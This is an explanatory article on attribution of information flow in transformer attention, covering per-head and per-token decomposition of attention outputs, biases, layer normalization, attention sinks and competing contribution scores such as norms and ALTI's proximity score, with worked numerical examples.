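# Attribution of information flow between tokens in transformer attention

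## How attention moves information between tokens

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), keeps a separate vector of numbers for each token, and updates these vectors through a stack of layers to predict the next token. Most of this computation processes each token's vector separately. Only the attention layers move information between positions, so a prediction at the end of a sentence can depend on a word at the beginning only through attention. Attribution of information flow means identifying which token supplied what information, through which part of the model, and how much it mattered. Researchers use it to explain single predictions and to find the parts of a model behind a given behaviour.

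### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Given the prompt "Rome is in", a good language model continues with "Italy". The model first looks up an embedding, a learned vector, for each of the three tokens. This vector has hundreds of entries in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. Each layer then computes an update for every token and adds it to that token's vector. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum of the embedding and all updates so far the residual stream. Layers affect one another only through it.

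A layer has two blocks. The attention block comes first and moves information between positions. The feed-forward block follows. It multiplies a token's vector $x$ by one learned matrix, applies a non-linear function $g$ to each entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = g(x W_{in})\, W_{out}$$

It does this at each position separately, so it can transform the information attention has just brought to a position but cannot move information between positions. Most current models also apply layer normalization, which rescales each vector just before it enters a block. After the last layer, a matrix converts the last token's vector into one number, called a logit, for each vocabulary entry, and a softmax function converts the logits into probabilities.

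Elhage and colleagues show what attention adds by removing all the layers from a transformer, so that it predicts the next token directly from the current token's embedding. Such a model can at best learn which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". At the word "in", it would have no access to "Rome".

### Inside one attention head

An attention block contains several heads, often a few dozen, which work in parallel and each add their output to the residual stream. Each head has four learned matrices, for queries, keys, values and outputs. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) gives the full calculation, which the example below follows with made-up numbers.

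The position that a head writes to is the destination token, here "in". The positions it reads from are the source tokens, here "Rome", "is" and "in" itself. The head multiplies the destination's vector by the query matrix to get a query $q_i$, and each source's vector by the key matrix to get a key $k_j$. The attention score measures how well the two match:

$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

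where $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, positive shares that sum to one:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Suppose the scores are 2 for "Rome", 0 for "is" and 1 for "in". Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which gives weights of 0.665, 0.090 and 0.245.

So far the head has only fixed the proportions. To produce something to mix, it multiplies each source's vector by the value matrix, which yields a short vector (64 or 128 entries is common), and the output matrix expands this back to the width of the residual stream. In a toy model with two-entry vectors, let the results be (2, 0) for "Rome", (0, 1) for "is" and (1, 1) for "in". The head weights them and adds them up:

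$$0.665\,(2,0) + 0.090\,(0,1) + 0.245\,(1,1) = (1.575,\ 0.335)$$

That sum goes into the residual stream of "in". Software mixes the values first and then applies the output matrix, but the result is the same, so the sum can be split exactly by head and source token.

The condition $m \le i$ under the sum is the causal mask. A model that generates text from left to right must not use tokens it has yet to predict, so it sets the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights zero. "Rome" can attend only to itself, "is" can attend to two positions, and "in" can attend to three. BERT, an older model that fills in blanks instead of continuing a text, has no such mask, and several findings about attention come from BERT.

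### The model as a graph

Because every update is an addition, one can draw the whole computation as a network of sums. In *Information Flow Routes*, Ferrando and Voita (2024) draw token representations as nodes and the added vectors as connections. Each token has two nodes per layer, one after the attention block and one after the feed-forward block. The first receives a connection from every visible source token through every head, plus the residual path, which carries the token's old vector forward unchanged. The second receives only the feed-forward output and the residual path.

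The graph gets large quickly. For a prompt of 100 tokens and a model with 32 layers of 32 heads, Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, count 6,302 nodes and 5,022,103 connections. The causal mask allows 5,050 pairs of destination and source tokens (1 + 2 + … + 100), so the 32 heads in each of the first 31 layers make 161,600 attention connections. Each of these layers also has 300 connections of other kinds, which brings their total to 5,018,900. In the last layer, only the final token's output affects the prediction, so that layer adds only 3,203. The nodes are 100 embeddings, 200 in each of the first 31 layers, and 2 in the last layer.

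Attention thus accounts for more than 99% of the connections, and the number of attention connections grows with the square of the prompt's length. At 200 tokens, the same model has about 20 million connections. Testing each connection by deleting it and rerunning the model would take five million runs to explain one predicted token of the shorter prompt, so scores that need only a single run are appealing.

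### Contribution, causal effect and the reason for the weight

What such a score means depends on the question behind it, and writing on attention often runs three questions together.

In the example, "Rome" contributed 0.665 × (2, 0) = (1.33, 0) to the vector at "in". This calculation picks out one term of a sum the model has already computed, and it takes the attention weights as given. Ferrando and Voita explicitly treat the weights of a particular run as constants, a convention known as frozen attention.

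Subtracting the contribution of "Rome" from the head's output leaves (0.245, 0.335). Masking "Rome" and recomputing the softmax instead raises the attention weights of the other two tokens to 0.269 for "is" and 0.731 for "in", and the output becomes (0.731, 1.000). A token's contribution can therefore differ from its causal effect within a single head, even before the change affects any later layer.

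One can also ask why "Rome" received a weight of 0.665. The queries and keys determine the weights, but once the weights are fixed, they don't affect what the head copies. For example, in "When Mary and John went to the store ...", the model should predict "Mary", and certain heads copy the name from "Mary" to the end of the sentence. The second "John" also matters a great deal, because the repetition marks John as the wrong answer and steers those heads' attention to "Mary". An attribution based only on what the heads copied would give the second "John" little credit for this.

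Researchers measure causal effect by intervening on the model as it runs. In ablation, they replace a component's output with something uninformative, such as zeros or the component's average output over many texts, and record how the model's output changes. Zeros are simpler, but they can push the model into states it never reaches in normal use.

Activation patching replaces one of a model's internal values with the value the model computes on a contrasting prompt. In the example from *PatchLens* (2026), the model runs on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and "The Colosseum is in", then runs again on the Colosseum prompt with one value taken from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that value carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks.

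Patching is therefore more selective than ablation, but it can miss components that contribute to the answer. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of patching between "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". This exposes the components that handle the person. It misses any component that registers "the answer is a country", because that is true of both prompts, however much the component contributes to the answer.

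A component can also contribute heavily and still have a small causal effect. When researchers ablate one of the name-copying heads in the Mary and John task, backup heads that were nearly idle before take over part of its work. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a measurement in which the compensation came to about 0.7 of the original contribution, so ablation would show only the remaining 0.3. The direction of patching matters for the same reason. If either of two heads is enough to produce the right answer, corrupting one in a normal run changes nothing, but restoring one in a corrupted run repairs the answer. Corrupting a component tests whether it is necessary, and restoring it tests whether it is sufficient. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) proves that even a careful sweep through the model cannot detect some kinds of interaction between components if it patches one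 place at a time. Interventions are still the best available check on an attribution, but their results depend on how they are done.

### The dispute over attention weights

For some years, many researchers ignored these distinctions and treated the attention weights as the explanation. The weights are positive, sum to one, and make attractive heat maps. In 2019, the practice drew strong criticism.

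In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that reads text word by word, with a single attention layer on top. They compared the attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance: the gradient, which is how sensitive the output is to a small change in the word, and the change in output when the word is left out. On film reviews, the weights' rank correlation averaged about 0.37 with gradients and 0.30 with leaving words out, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also easily found different weights that gave the same prediction. In one negative review, shifting the attention from "waste" to "was" left the model's output at 0.01.

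Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, reached a similar conclusion by removing attention weights. They set the largest weight to zero, rescaled the rest, and found that the classifier's decision did not change in the vast majority of cases. When they removed items in order of importance until the decision flipped, ranking by gradient often required fewer removals than ranking by attention weight.

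Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied within months in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They accepted the weak correlations but objected to the swapped weights. They argued that a model learns its attention together with everything else, so weights that an experimenter substitutes separately for each text do not belong to any model that training would produce. They also argued that the existence of a second explanation does not refute the first. Some of the test cases, they showed, were poor. On a news classification task, forcing all weights to be equal lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy) only from 0.964 to 0.960, so attention had hardly anything to explain. Where attention did matter, the learned weights were informative. On a task of detecting diabetes from hospital records, a simple word-by-word classifier scored 0.753 when guided by the recurrent model's weights, compared with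 0.404 with equal weights and 0.503 with weights from a model trained to attend differently.

Both sides were partly right, and one of Jain and Wallace's results suggests why attention weights correlated weakly with gradients. When they replaced the recurrent network with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation on film reviews rose to about 0.65. A recurrent network blends neighbouring words before the attention step, so a large weight on the position of "waste" need not be a large weight on the word "waste". Transformers also blend words, in every layer. In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) trained a six-layer transformer to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural, and compared its attention weights with the effect of blanking out each input word. The correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and between −0.11 and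 0.29 in the other five.

The argument went on for years, mostly over text classifiers. *Is Attention Explanation?* (Bibal, Cardon and colleagues, 2022) reviewed the literature and noted that few studies dealt with several heads at once, although transformers normally have several. Dangal and Shakya (2026) extended the argument to small generative models in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*. They raised the attention that four models paid to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16–24%. Retrieval of earlier context did not improve in GPT-2 or the smaller of two LLaMA models, may have got worse in the larger one, and showed a mixed effect near zero in OPT-1.3B. However, they confirmed the extra attention only at a distance of five tokens, and the null results concern longer distances, so the experiment is less decisive than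 it looks.

Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Attention is Not Only a Weight* that a head's output depends on both the attention weight and the transformed vector it scales. A weight of 0.7 on a vector of length 0.2 moves less than a weight of 0.2 on a vector of length 3. Earlier work had found that many heads in BERT put much of their weight on [SEP], a marker that separates passages and has no content of its own, and that changing those weights barely affected the predictions. Kobayashi and colleagues found that the transformed vectors for [SEP] were short, and tended to be shortest where the weight was highest (a rank correlation of −0.69), so the heads copied almost nothing from [SEP] despite their high attention weights.

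## Splitting an attention layer's output by head and source token

An attention layer with many heads writes a sum to the destination token, with one term for each pair of head and source token. The individual terms don't appear when a model runs, because the software merges the heads in one matrix multiplication and keeps only the total, but a few lines of algebra recover them.

### From concatenated heads to a double sum

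Leave biases and normalization aside for now. Let $x_j$ be the vector of source token $j$ as it enters the attention block, and let $a_{ij}^h$ be the attention weight that head $h$ at destination $i$ gives to it. Each head first mixes the value vectors of the tokens it can see:

$$z_i^h = \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, x_j W_V^h$$

BERT-base has 12 heads, and each $z_i^h$ has 64 entries. The layer concatenates these 12 vectors into one with 768 entries and multiplies it by a $768 \times 768$ output matrix $W_O$.

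The first 64 rows of $W_O$ only ever multiply entries from head 1, the next 64 only entries from head 2, and so on. Cutting the matrix into these blocks, $W_O^1$ to $W_O^H$, therefore turns the large product into a sum of small ones:

$$[\,z_i^1\;\; z_i^2\;\cdots\; z_i^H\,]\,W_O = \sum_h z_i^h W_O^h$$

The last step is to substitute the formula for $z_i^h$ and move each block inside the sum over source tokens:

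$$\sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, x_j W_V^h W_O^h = \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, x_j W_{OV}^h$$

The matrix $W_{OV}^h = W_V^h W_O^h$ is the same for every text. Multiplying $x_j$ by this matrix gives the transformed source vector, and scaling that vector by the attention weight gives the contribution vector.

Kobayashi and colleagues wrote the output of a single head this way in 2020, and Elhage and colleagues made the sum over heads central to their framework a year later. McCormick (2025), commenting on that framework, argues that the output matrix belongs with the values, and that it is clearer to apply the attention weights after the output step. Software applies the weights first because mixing vectors of 64 entries takes less computation than mixing vectors of 768. Many current models also let several heads share one value matrix to save memory. The split still works because each head keeps its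 own attention weights and its own block of $W_O$.

### A two-dimensional example

Suppose a destination token attends to two source tokens, A and B, through two heads. We set the residual vector to zero and omit biases to keep the arithmetic short.

| Head | Source | Attention weight | Transformed source vector | Contribution vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 0.75 | (4, 0) | (3, 0) |
| 1 | B | 0.25 | (0, 4) | (0, 1) |
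| 2 | A | 0.50 | (−2, 2) | (−1, 1) |
| 2 | B | 0.50 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The nonzero contribution vectors are (3, 0) and (−1, 1) from A and (0, 1) from B, and they add up to (2, 2). Head 2 gives half its attention to B, but its contribution vector from B is zero.

The software would also get (2, 2), but by concatenating the heads' mixed values and then multiplying by the output matrix. Suppose the mixed values are (3, 1) for head 1 and (1, 0) for head 2, and the output matrix has the rows (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, 1). The first two rows are head 1's block, and the last two are head 2's. The concatenated vector is (3, 1, 1, 0), and multiplying it by the matrix gives 3(1, 0) + 1(0, 1) + 1(−1, 1) + 0(1, 1) = (2, 2).

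We can also group the terms by source token, where A supplies (2, 1) and B supplies (0, 1), or by head, where head 1 supplies (3, 1) and head 2 supplies (−1, 1). Every grouping gives the same total, but grouping by token hides that the two heads' contributions from A have opposite signs along the first axis. Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, add the heads' vectors for each source token and then measure the result, whereas Ferrando and Voita measure each head's vector separately and then add the scores. The two methods can rank the same tokens differently.

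### The residual vector

In a real layer, the sum also includes the residual vector $x_i$, the destination's own vector from before the attention block, which is usually large. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2021) compared the length of the summed contribution from other tokens with the length of the token's own contribution in BERT-base. Other tokens supplied 97% on average when measured by attention weights alone, and 85% when measured by the lengths of the vectors that attention wrote. Their share fell to 22% when the residual vector was counted as part of the token's own contribution, and to 19% when normalization was also included.

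The share also depended on model size. It was 37% in BERT-tiny, which has few layers, and 15% in BERT-large. These models all fill in blanks, and most of the words in their input are already correct and only need preserving, so the percentages may not apply to models that predict the next token.

### Where the biases go

Many models add learned constants, called biases. Each head may add a value bias $b_V^h$ to every value vector, and the layer may add an output bias $b_O$ to the total. The output bias plainly comes from no token. The value bias looks as if it does, because the head adds it to each source's value vector, but its total effect doesn't depend on the sources:

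$$\sum_j a_{ij}^h\, b_V^h W_O^h = \Big(\sum_j a_{ij}^h\Big)\, b_V^h W_O^h = b_V^h W_O^h$$

Since the attention weights sum to one, the head adds this same vector whatever it attends to. The documentation of TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing module*, part of a software library for studying transformers, gives the resulting rule for moving all value biases into a single constant for the layer:

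$$b = b_O + \sum_h b_V^h W_O^h$$

Query and key biases can affect the layer's output only through the attention weights. In the original transformer design, a key bias has no effect, because it adds the same amount to all of a destination token's attention scores, which leaves their softmax unchanged.

In their 2020 and 2021 papers, Kobayashi and colleagues leave the value bias inside each token's transformed vector instead of separating it. Suppose that head 1 in the example had a value bias that became (0, 4) after the output step. Leaving it inside would change A's vector from (3, 0) to (3, 3) and B's from (0, 1) to (0, 2). The total would be the same as with a separate bias term. But the extra (0, 3) in A's vector carries no information from A, because any token with a weight of 0.75 would have received it.

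Bias terms can make up a considerable share of a token's vector. Mickus, Paperno and Constant (2022), in *How to Dissect a Muppet*, split BERT's token vectors into four terms: the input embedding, the attention outputs, the feed-forward outputs, and a bias term that collects everything constant or nearly constant, including the biases of all layers and the mean subtractions in normalization. They measured each term's share as its dot product with the whole vector, divided by that vector's squared length, so that the four shares sum to one. The bias term made up as much as 23% of the final output, and at layer 11 it was the largest of the four. A method that spreads such a term over the tokens, or drops it, can give noticeably different results.

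GPT-OSS, a family of open-weight models from OpenAI, is an exception to the rule that value biases have a constant effect. Each head has a learned score for an extra, empty token, usually called a sink, and the exponential of that score is added to the softmax denominator. In the "Rome is in" example, the exponentials of the three scores added up to 11.11. A sink with a score of 1 would add 2.72, and the three attention weights would then sum to 0.80 instead of 1. The value bias would be scaled to 80% of its strength, and that percentage would change with the text. The bias still belongs to no source token, but one can no longer fold it into a fixed constant. gokamoda (2026) works through the algebra.

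### Making normalization linear

Layer normalization is harder to split, because it isn't linear. For a vector $u$ with $d$ entries,

$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = \gamma \odot \frac{u - \mu(u)}{\sigma(u)} + \beta$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are learned vectors, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and the fraction subtracts the mean $\mu(u)$ of the entries and divides by their standard deviation $\sigma(u)$. If $u$ is a sum, one can subtract the mean and multiply by $\gamma$ term by term. The division is the obstacle, since the standard deviation of a sum is not the sum of the standard deviations. The usual remedy is to take the value of $\sigma(u)$ from the forward pass (the ordinary run of the model on the text) and treat it as a fixed number. Normalization then becomes a matrix multiplication plus a constant:

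$$\mathrm{LN}(u) = uL + \beta, \qquad L = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(I - \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top}\Big)\,\mathrm{diag}(\gamma)$$

The bracket subtracts the mean, and the diagonal matrix applies $\gamma$. Many current models use RMSNorm, a variant with no mean subtraction and no $\beta$, so $L$ only rescales each entry.

For example, the vector $u$ = (4, 0) is the sum of (6, 0) and (−2, 0). Its mean and standard deviation are both 2, so with $\gamma$ set to ones and $\beta$ to zero, it normalizes to (1, −1). Centering each part and dividing by the same standard deviation of 2 gives contributions of (1.5, −1.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), which add up to (1, −1). If (−2, 0) is deleted before normalization, the remaining vector (6, 0) has a standard deviation of 3, and the output is still (1, −1). Deleting the part has no effect, despite its nonzero contribution, because the standard deviation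 changes too. Vectors with two entries exaggerate this, since normalizing them almost always gives (1, −1) or (−1, 1), but the same adjustment happens in vectors with thousands of entries.

Writers disagree about whether to call this split exact. Kobayashi and colleagues describe it as a decomposition "without any approximation". *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) uses the same arithmetic to separate a token's embedding from its position embedding in the first layer, but calls the result approximate because both parts still influence the shared standard deviation. Both descriptions are defensible because the parts add up exactly but are not independent of one another.

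### Normalization before or after the layer

GPT-style models normalize each token's vector on its way into the attention block and add the result to an unnormalized residual stream:

$$x_i' = x_i + \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, \mathrm{LN}(x_j)\, W_{OV}^h + b$$

Each source token's scale, $\sigma(x_j)$, is computed from $x_j$ alone, so we can find what a head wrote from token $j$ by using the normalized vector the model computed. We need to hold the scale fixed only for a further step, such as dividing $x_j$ itself into the updates that earlier layers wrote to it. Ferrando and Voita fix it from the start and write the transformed vector as $x_j L_j W_{OV}^h$. The normalization bias $\beta$ then passes through every head like a value bias. Because the attention weights sum to one, it becomes another constant, $\beta W_{OV}^h$, that isn't attributed to any token.

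BERT-style models normalize after adding the attention output to the residual vector. Let $y_i$ be that sum, including the constant $b$. Ferrando and colleagues start from this arrangement, which gives

$$x_i' = \mathrm{LN}(y_i) = x_i L + \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\, x_j W_{OV}^h L + bL + \beta$$

Here a single scale, $\sigma(y_i)$, divides every term and depends on all of them, so splitting even one layer requires holding the scale fixed. The residual vector also goes through $L$, so it doesn't pass to the next layer unchanged as it does in a GPT-style model. The output bias becomes $bL$, and $\beta$ is a separate final term.

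Gemma-2, a model family from Google, normalizes each block's input and also normalizes its output before adding it to the residual stream. Splitting the output by head and source token then requires a fixed scale for the second normalization as well.

### Checking the sum numerically

The decomposition is algebraically exact, but an implementation can easily omit a bias or read a vector on the wrong side of a normalization step. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (Vicidomini, 2026), a study of how 14 small language models represent whether a statement is true, includes a check for such mistakes. The check records a layer's total attention and feed-forward updates, without splitting attention by head or source token, and compares their sum with the change in the residual stream from one layer to the next.

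In float32, which keeps about seven significant digits, the median relative error was between 0.65 × 10⁻⁷ and 1.23 × 10⁻⁷ across the study's runs, about the size of the format's rounding error. The sum also held for the study's two mixture-of-experts models, in which each token goes through only a few of many feed-forward networks.

In lower precision, the check fails even when the code is right. It subtracts two large vectors to get a small update, and rounding can erase the difference. The 16-bit format bfloat16, for example, can only represent steps of 0.5 around 100. If one entry of the residual stream goes from 100 to 100.2, bfloat16 stores both values as 100 and the update seems to be zero. Float32 has steps smaller than 0.00001 there.

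Vicidomini used the median instead of the maximum for a related reason. When a layer adds almost nothing, calculating the relative error means dividing by a number close to zero, which makes the error huge. This happened in one late layer, which the study then left out of its interpretation.

The check can detect when updates are read at the wrong point in the model, as happened with Gemma-2. Reading them at the outputs of the attention and feed-forward modules, which works for Llama and Qwen models, gave a median relative error of 0.94, so the reconstruction was almost entirely wrong. Reading them after Gemma-2's extra normalization reduced the error to 8 × 10⁻⁸.

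An error that small shows that the updates sum correctly, but not that each attention update was divided correctly among heads and tokens. To check the division, one would compare the double sum over heads and tokens with the recorded attention update. Mickus and colleagues had earlier checked their four-term split of BERT, which carries every term through all the later normalizations, and found that it matched the model's vectors to within 10⁻⁷.

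### What the split holds fixed

A correct sum describes one forward pass but doesn't predict what the model would do with different vectors. Suppose the example comes from a GPT-style layer, with normalization already included in the transformed vectors, and someone doubles token A's vector before it enters the block. If the attention weights and the normalization scale stay fixed, A's contributions double to (6, 0) and (−2, 2), and the total becomes (4, 3). The real layer would still return (2, 2), because normalization cancels the doubling. Changing the direction of A's vector would also change its keys, which would shift the attention weights of both A and B through the softmax.

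Freezing the attention weights leaves out how the queries and keys produced them. Explaining that requires a separate split of the attention score. But freezing the weights makes the layer linear, so one can divide each source vector into its own earlier parts and trace these back through many layers.

A third choice, alongside freezing attention and fixing the scale, is how to treat the feed-forward block. Ferrando and Voita treat its output as one undivided vector. This loses no information about movement between tokens within a layer, because the block reads and writes at the same position. But the block's input already mixes information from several tokens, and the undivided output doesn't show which of them contributed to it. It also skews comparisons with attention heads, since, as Ferrando and Voita note, feed-forward blocks generally score higher, partly because each head is only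 a small part of its attention block.

Replacing the feed-forward block with a linear approximation would not solve this. Mickus and colleagues used almost 900,000 tokens to fit the best linear map from input to output for each feed-forward block in BERT, and 30–60% of the variance remained unexplained. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) instead extends the freezing to the feed-forward block by treating each neuron's activation as a fixed weight on the vector the neuron writes, just as an attention weight multiplies a transformed source vector. The block's output then also becomes an exact sum, with one term per neuron, but the activations are frozen along with the attention weights.

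## Turning each contribution into a number

A contribution vector has as many entries as the residual stream has dimensions. To rank thousands of connections, researchers reduce each vector to a single number, its contribution score. They use several rules, which can give different results even for a very small sum.

The table shows how six rules score the four connections of the two-dimensional example, whose contribution vectors add up to (2, 2). In the formulas, $a$ is the attention weight, $v$ the value vector before the output matrix, $c$ the contribution vector and $y$ the sum of the contribution vectors. A subscript 2 marks the Euclidean norm (a vector's ordinary length), and a subscript 1 marks the L1 norm (the sum of the absolute values of its entries). Scores are given as shares of their row's total.

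| Rule | Formula | A, head 1: (3, 0) | A, head 2: (−1, 1) | B, head 1: (0, 1) | B, head 2: (0, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | $a$ | 0.375 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Weight times value norm | $a\,\lVert v\rVert_2$ | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| Euclidean norm | $\lVert c\rVert_2$ | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0 |
| L1 norm | $\lVert c\rVert_1$ | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0 |
| Proximity score | $\max(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1-\lVert y-c\rVert_1)$ | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
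| Signed projection | $c\cdot y\,/\,\lVert y\rVert_2^2$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |

### Attention weight alone

The attention weight is the easiest score to get, because the model has already computed it. But in the example, it assigns a quarter of the credit to a connection that adds nothing to the residual stream. The weights also sum to one in every head, so a head that adds almost nothing gets as much total credit as the head that adds the most in that layer.

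*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) tests scores on sentences in which one word determines a grammatical choice. In "The pictures of Martha [blank] not disgust Anne", the plural "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does". BERT chose correctly in 96% of such cases, so it must have used the deciding words somewhere. Yet the attention weights identified these words less accurately than random scores did. Multiplying the weights by the lengths of the transformed vectors made the scores considerably more accurate.

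### Attention sinks

Attention weights are most misleading for attention sinks, which are positions that many destination tokens attend to heavily, whatever the text is about. In language models the sink is usually the first token. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), Xiao and colleagues named the phenomenon after trying to make long-running text generation more efficient by keeping only the most recent tokens in memory. The model's predictions collapsed once the first few tokens dropped out, and recovered when the researchers kept the first four tokens permanently.

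The usual explanation is that attention weights must sum to one, so a head with nothing to add still has to put its attention somewhere. A token with a very short transformed vector is a harmless place for it. Fesser, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks*, prove how short the vector must be. If a head gives the sink a weight of at least $1-\epsilon$, its output is no longer than $\delta$, and no transformed vector is longer than $V$, then the sink's transformed vector $t_s$ satisfies

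$$\lVert t_s\rVert_2 \le \frac{\delta+\epsilon V}{1-\epsilon}$$

Suppose the sink receives 95% of the attention, the output is at most 0.1 long, and the other tokens' transformed vectors are each at most 10 long. The other tokens' weighted vectors then add up to a vector at most 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 long. The sink's weighted vector can therefore be at most 0.1 + 0.5 = 0.6 long, and its transformed vector at most 0.6 / 0.95 ≈ 0.63 long.

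Measurements in real models fit this account. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) reports that in five open models from the Gemma, LLaMA and Mistral families, the sink's value vector was typically 5–30% as long as an ordinary one in the same head. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) finds the same mismatch in models that process images as well as text. In most of the model families it covers, sinks within the image received 29–77% of the attention paid to the image but supplied only 3–16% of the output's length. Subtracting their contribution barely changed the output's direction.

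Some sinks do contribute, though. Gemma-4 was the exception in that study because its image sinks had value vectors of ordinary size. Fesser and colleagues found both kinds of sink in DINOv2, an image model. Most sinks in its early and middle layers had value vectors less than a fifth of the usual length. Many in deeper layers had value vectors of normal length and sent nearly the same update to every position. Both kinds look the same in an attention map, so discarding every sink would also discard some real contributions.

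An empty sink can still matter to the model. When Fesser and colleagues removed the attention to such sinks, the final representations changed a great deal, presumably because other tokens then received more weight. Replacing the sinks' value vectors with zeros hardly changed the representations. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes a similar test on the first token, in heads that gave it more than 75% of their attention, and also concludes that its value carries no useful information.

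### Adding the length of the vector

The obvious correction is to multiply the attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. *Attention as a Routing Graph* (Manvi and Tajreen, 2026) uses the length of the value vector before the output matrix is applied (the value norm). This vector has few entries and is already available, but the output matrix can stretch some vectors more than others. In the example, head 2's value vector for A is (2, 0), and the output matrix turns it into (−2, 2), which is 1.41 times as long. Head 1's output matrix leaves lengths unchanged. The value norm therefore gives the contributions (−1, 1) and (0, 1) equal scores, although (−1, 1) is longer.

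Manvi and Tajreen found that ranking connections by this product worked only slightly better than ranking them by attention weight when GPT-2 Small had to continue a repeated pattern. But they had already excluded the first token, where the two rules should differ most.

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed measuring the contribution vector itself in 2020:

$$\lVert c\rVert_2 = a\,\lVert t\rVert_2$$

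where $t$ is the transformed source vector. The lengths of these vectors varied enough in BERT-base to matter. Within a head, their standard deviation averaged 22% of the mean, and in the most uneven head they ranged from 0.96 to 12.66. Common words had shorter vectors. A word's frequency rank, counted from the most common word, had a correlation of 0.75 with vector length but only 0.06 with attention weight. BERT thus seems to play down frequent words by shortening what it copies from them, which attention weights would not reveal.

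They also tested the score on a German-to-English translation model. They paired each English word with the highest-scoring German word and compared the pairs with human annotations. In the best layer, the error rate was 25.0% with the Euclidean norm and 29.8% with attention weights, compared with 28.4% for fast_align, a standard alignment program. Agreement with human word pairs is only indirect evidence of what the model used, but it would be surprising if a worse measure of information flow agreed with them more.

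The 2021 version by Kobayashi and colleagues, which also counts the residual vector and normalization, did poorly on the grammar sentences in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*. By its scores, BERT appeared almost unable to use the words that determine the correct answer. The method assigns most of the contribution to the residual vector because that vector is long, even when a much shorter vector from another token determines the answer.

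Euclidean norms also ignore direction. If one head writes (5, 0) and another writes (−5, 0), both get a high score, although they cancel out. In the example, (−1, 1) gets 26% of the credit even though its first entry has the opposite sign from the total's.

### ALTI's case against the Euclidean norm

Ferrando and colleagues raised two objections to the Euclidean norm when they introduced ALTI (Aggregation of Layer-wise Token-to-token Interactions) in 2022.

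On film-review sentences, the outputs of attention blocks tended to point in similar directions. The transformed vectors that make up each output varied much more in direction, especially in early layers. Two vectors of equal length can therefore differ greatly in how far they move the sum towards its final position.

They also object that the Euclidean norm squares every entry, which gives extra weight to the few entries of a transformer's vectors that are often far larger than the rest. Suppose one entry of a 768-entry vector is 20 and the other 767 are 0.5. The large entry supplies 400 of the 592 under the square root, or 68%. In the L1 norm, it supplies 20 of 403.5, or 5%.

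Switching to the L1 norm deals with the outliers but not with direction. It also gives more weight to vectors that are spread over several entries. The vector (−1, 1) has an L1 norm of 2 and a Euclidean norm of 1.41, while (3, 0) has a norm of 3 under both, so the share of (−1, 1) in the example rises from 0.26 to 0.33.

### The proximity score

ALTI's own rule measures how close each contribution vector lies to the sum:

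$$\mathrm{proximity}(c, y) = \max\big(0,\ \lVert y\rVert_1 - \lVert y-c\rVert_1\big)$$

The method then divides each score by the total of all scores at that destination. Ferrando and colleagues explain that a vector contributes more the nearer it is to the sum, and contributes nothing if its distance from the sum exceeds the sum's L1 norm.

Since $y$ is the sum of all the contributions, $y-c$ is the sum without $c$. The proximity score can therefore be read more simply as a leave-one-out measure, the amount by which the sum's L1 norm falls when one contribution is removed. *Harmonic Circuit* (Yu and Xia, 2026), a study of models that write music, defines it this way from the start.

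In the example, the sum (2, 2) has an L1 norm of 4. Removing (0, 1) leaves (2, 1), with a norm of 3, so (0, 1) scores 1. Removing (3, 0) leaves (−1, 2), which also has a norm of 3, so (3, 0) scores 1 too, although it is three times as long. Removing the first two of its 3 units lowers the first entry of the sum from 2 to 0, but removing the third takes that entry to −1, which increases the norm by 1. Removing (−1, 1) leaves (3, 1), whose norm is still 4, so (−1, 1) scores zero even though removing it changes the sum's direction.

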